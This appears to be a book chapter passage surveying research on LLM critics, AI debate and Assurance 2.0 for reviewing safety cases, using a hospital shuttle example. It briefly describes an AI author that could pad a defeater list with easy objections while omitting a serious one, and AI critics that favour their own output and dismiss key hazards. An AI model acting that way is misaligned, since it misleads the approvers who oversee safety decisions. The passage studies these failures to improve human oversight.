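*LLMs as Judges* had four language models produce 960 reviews of four published assurance cases. One case, for a pump that delivers painkillers, used the same label for two claims, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Only the second claim had support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the first as unsupported. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported both, so one of its objections was a false alarm. The models usually found at least half of the duplicate labels but sometimes overlooked claims that the document marked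 as unfinished.

The researchers had no agreed list of the flaws in these cases, so they could not calculate a detection rate. One researcher rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was. The models all gave the cases middling scores, but their agreement on individual scores was close to chance, which may be partly because the scores varied so little. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably overlook fewer marked gaps.

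*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's defeaters with 123 that human analysts had written for claims in two assurance cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. Given one claim at a time, the model fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15 percent.

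The defeaters that the model missed tended to be doubts about an assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal, and the model did not generate the human analysts' doubt about whether that was the right signal to monitor. For the drone, it did generate five plausible defeaters that the analysts had left out, including bird attacks, which do happen. It also generated far-fetched ones, such as budget constraints, but the paper gives no count of these.

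Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, doubt that such tests show much. The examples came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so a model might have been repeating defeaters it had already seen. The examples were also small academic ones, far simpler than a real aircraft's documentation. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the AI with people using a checklist of common defeaters, which would be cheaper. They also point out that an ordinary hazard analysis should have found some of the published defeaters, such as a power failure. The shuttle's shared battery is one of these. An approver would be glad to learn of it from any source, but a company that relied on a critic to find it would be making up for a poor hazard analysis.

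In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), practitioners reviewed 171 AI-written defeaters and judged about 5 percent to be beyond repair. About 52 percent were specific about what was wrong, where and why. In a separate study in the same work, eight practitioners added about 32 percent of the model's suggestions to their own assurance cases. People alone found about 23 percent of the defeaters in that study, and the model alone found about 30 percent.

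If people and the model both found the other 47 percent, we can use that overlap to estimate how many defeaters they both missed, much as planted errors can be used to estimate the number of real ones. Out of every 100 defeaters found, people found 70, the model found 77, and 47 were found by both. If they searched independently, the total would be about 115 (70 × 77 / 47), so both would have missed about 15. The true number is probably higher, because people and models are likely to find the same defeaters easy to spot.

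Viger argues that a critic's mistakes are safer than an author's, because a false objection leads to too much caution while a false claim leads to too much confidence. This is true of any single objection, but an approver who has dismissed twenty bad ones may dismiss the next one without reading it properly.

Judging objections is also hard. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compared two experts' ratings of the defeaters from Viger's project. For a cruise-control system, the experts rated whether each defeater gave a specific reason, a generic one or none. They agreed 56 percent of the time, slightly less than the 57 percent expected by chance. They agreed more, but still only moderately, on which part of the case a defeater attacked.

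Gohar and Lutz's raters agreed far more closely, but they had the easier task of judging whether the model's defeater matched one already on a list, which an approver doesn't have. Rohlinger and colleagues propose software that rates defeaters automatically, trained on ratings the two experts agreed on. It may sort the clear cases well, but an approver mostly needs help with the disputed ones.

### Critics and debates with a human judge

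Outside safety engineering, researchers have tested whether AI critics help people find mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people shown a model's criticisms of a written summary noticed about 50 percent more flaws than people without them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so their main contribution was to remove some of the false alarms.

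In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false argument would be harder to defend than to expose. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a single round of arguments did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer debates worked better in a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, which used people as the debaters. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing from one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

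Akbir Khan and colleagues then used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges could not read the text, but software showed them which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on public controversies instead of set texts. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after a debate than after advice from one AI.

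Most of these judges chose between two answers, one of which was right, whereas a safety approver has to decide whether a long document leaves anything out. A debater assigned to attack the shuttle's safety case has a reason to look for the shared battery, because finding it would easily win the debate. But if neither debater thinks of the battery, the approver may hear an excellent debate about another issue, such as tyre grip, and become more confident in the safety case.

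### Arguments built to be checked

Reviewers can also do more if the argument is easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby advocate Assurance 2.0, which breaks an argument into small steps of five standard kinds. In each step, the supporting claims should together guarantee the claim above them. If they cannot, the author has to label the step as uncertain and justify it with special care. Authors and reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and the author has to refute each one or list it openly as a remaining risk. The use of defeaters draws on eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as people remove the reasons to doubt it.

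Consider one branch of the shuttle's safety case:

1. Whenever the detection computer fails, the backup brake engages. *Evidence:* 40 tests in which engineers crashed the software.
2. Whenever the backup brake engages, the shuttle stops within four metres. *Evidence:* a log of braking distances.
3. Therefore, whenever the detection computer fails, the shuttle stops within four metres.

Statement 3 follows from statements 1 and 2, so software that checks the logic would accept this argument. But statement 1 is false because of the shared battery, and no check of the logic can reveal that. The table shows which checks should catch this flaw and four others.

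| Flaw | Checking the logic | Rerunning the evidence | Separating results from their interpretation | Searching for defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft leaves out statement 2 | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| The log records 38 successful tests, not 40 | No | Yes | No | Only if someone opens the log |
| The tests covered software crashes, but statement 1 covers every failure | No | No | Yes | Probably |
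| The computer and brake share a battery | No | No | Perhaps | Only if someone thinks of it |
| Four metres is too far on a crowded path | No | No | No | Only if someone thinks of it |

"Rerunning the evidence" means each number in the draft comes with its data and calculation, so anyone can repeat the calculation with a click. This would also have caught the wrong leak limit in the Idaho chapter, if the number had been linked to the design document. It cannot show that the engineers ran the right tests.

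Under Assurance 2.0, authors should state what a test measured separately from what they take it to mean. Here the measured claim is that the brake engaged in 40 software crashes, and the useful claim is that it engages whenever the computer fails. A reviewer who sees both claims together may ask how else a computer can fail, and could then easily think of the power supply.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest measuring the weight of evidence, for example with log(P(E | C) / P(E | not C)). This compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false. Let C be the claim that the brake works without the shuttle's main battery. The battery stayed connected in all 40 tests, so the tests would have succeeded whether or not C is true. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the 40 successful tests provide no evidence about C, and another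 4,000 of the same kind would not change that.

Checking the structure can still expose real mistakes. Feakins and colleagues found one in a published safety case template for AI models. The claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence was enough. Software could detect this kind of gap in every document it checks.

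Software can check the logic itself only after the claims are translated into a formal language. Bloomfield and Rushby report that a language model can do this, after which a logic program looks for contradictions. But if the model translates "the computer fails" as "the software crashes", the program will check a different argument from the one the approver signs, so someone has to compare the translation with the original.

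It is less clear how well language models connect claims in the first place. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) had GPT-4o write assurance cases and link their parts, then compared the links with those in human-written versions. They concluded that GPT-4o captured the content more reliably than the structure. But their content measure, as they define it, pairs each human-written statement with an AI-written one without requiring the two to be similar, and the average similarity was 0.1 or lower on a scale where 1 is identical. The comparison of links relies on the same pairs, so it mainly shows that the AI's arguments differed from the human ones, not that they were worse.

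Breaking an argument into small steps also makes its total uncertainty easier to see. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. All seven parts of the fragment had to hold, so 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent confidence in each part. The plan for the 200-page shuttle case had 60 decisive statements. With 99.3 percent confidence in each and independent doubts, confidence that all 60 are true would be only about 66 percent.

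A list of defeaters can falsely reassure the approver if an AI author fills it with forty easy objections and refutes them all, but leaves out a serious one.

### When the author and the critic share blind spots

The flaws left in an AI-written draft are ones the model did not notice or correct, and a critic built on the same model may overlook them for the same reason. A test with planted errors could therefore overestimate such a critic even more than it overestimates a human reviewer. A better test would use mistakes that people later found in that model's earlier drafts.

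An AI critic may also prefer work like its own. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that models tested on its research tasks preferred their own output to better human work. A model asked to compare its own draft with an engineer's list of hazards could therefore dismiss the most important hazard on the list. Claude declared a similar conflict of interest when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

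Asking the same model many times does not solve this. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and then revises them, but used language models for all the experts. They value the method because others can reproduce the result. But a panel with a shared blind spot will also reproduce the same mistake every time, and its agreement will look like confirmation. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in people from outside the developer to find defeaters.

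A model from another company should help more, though it has probably learned from many of the same textbooks and accident reports. Giving the critic different information may matter more than using a different model. A critic that receives the maintenance records and wiring diagrams, but not the draft, cannot follow the draft's headings.

A critic can point out that four metres is a long way to stop on a path full of patients, and a logic checker can confirm that the brake meets the four-metre limit. The approver still has to decide what none of these checks can settle: whether the limit is acceptable, which remaining risks the hospital should run, and whether the search for defeaters has gone on long enough.
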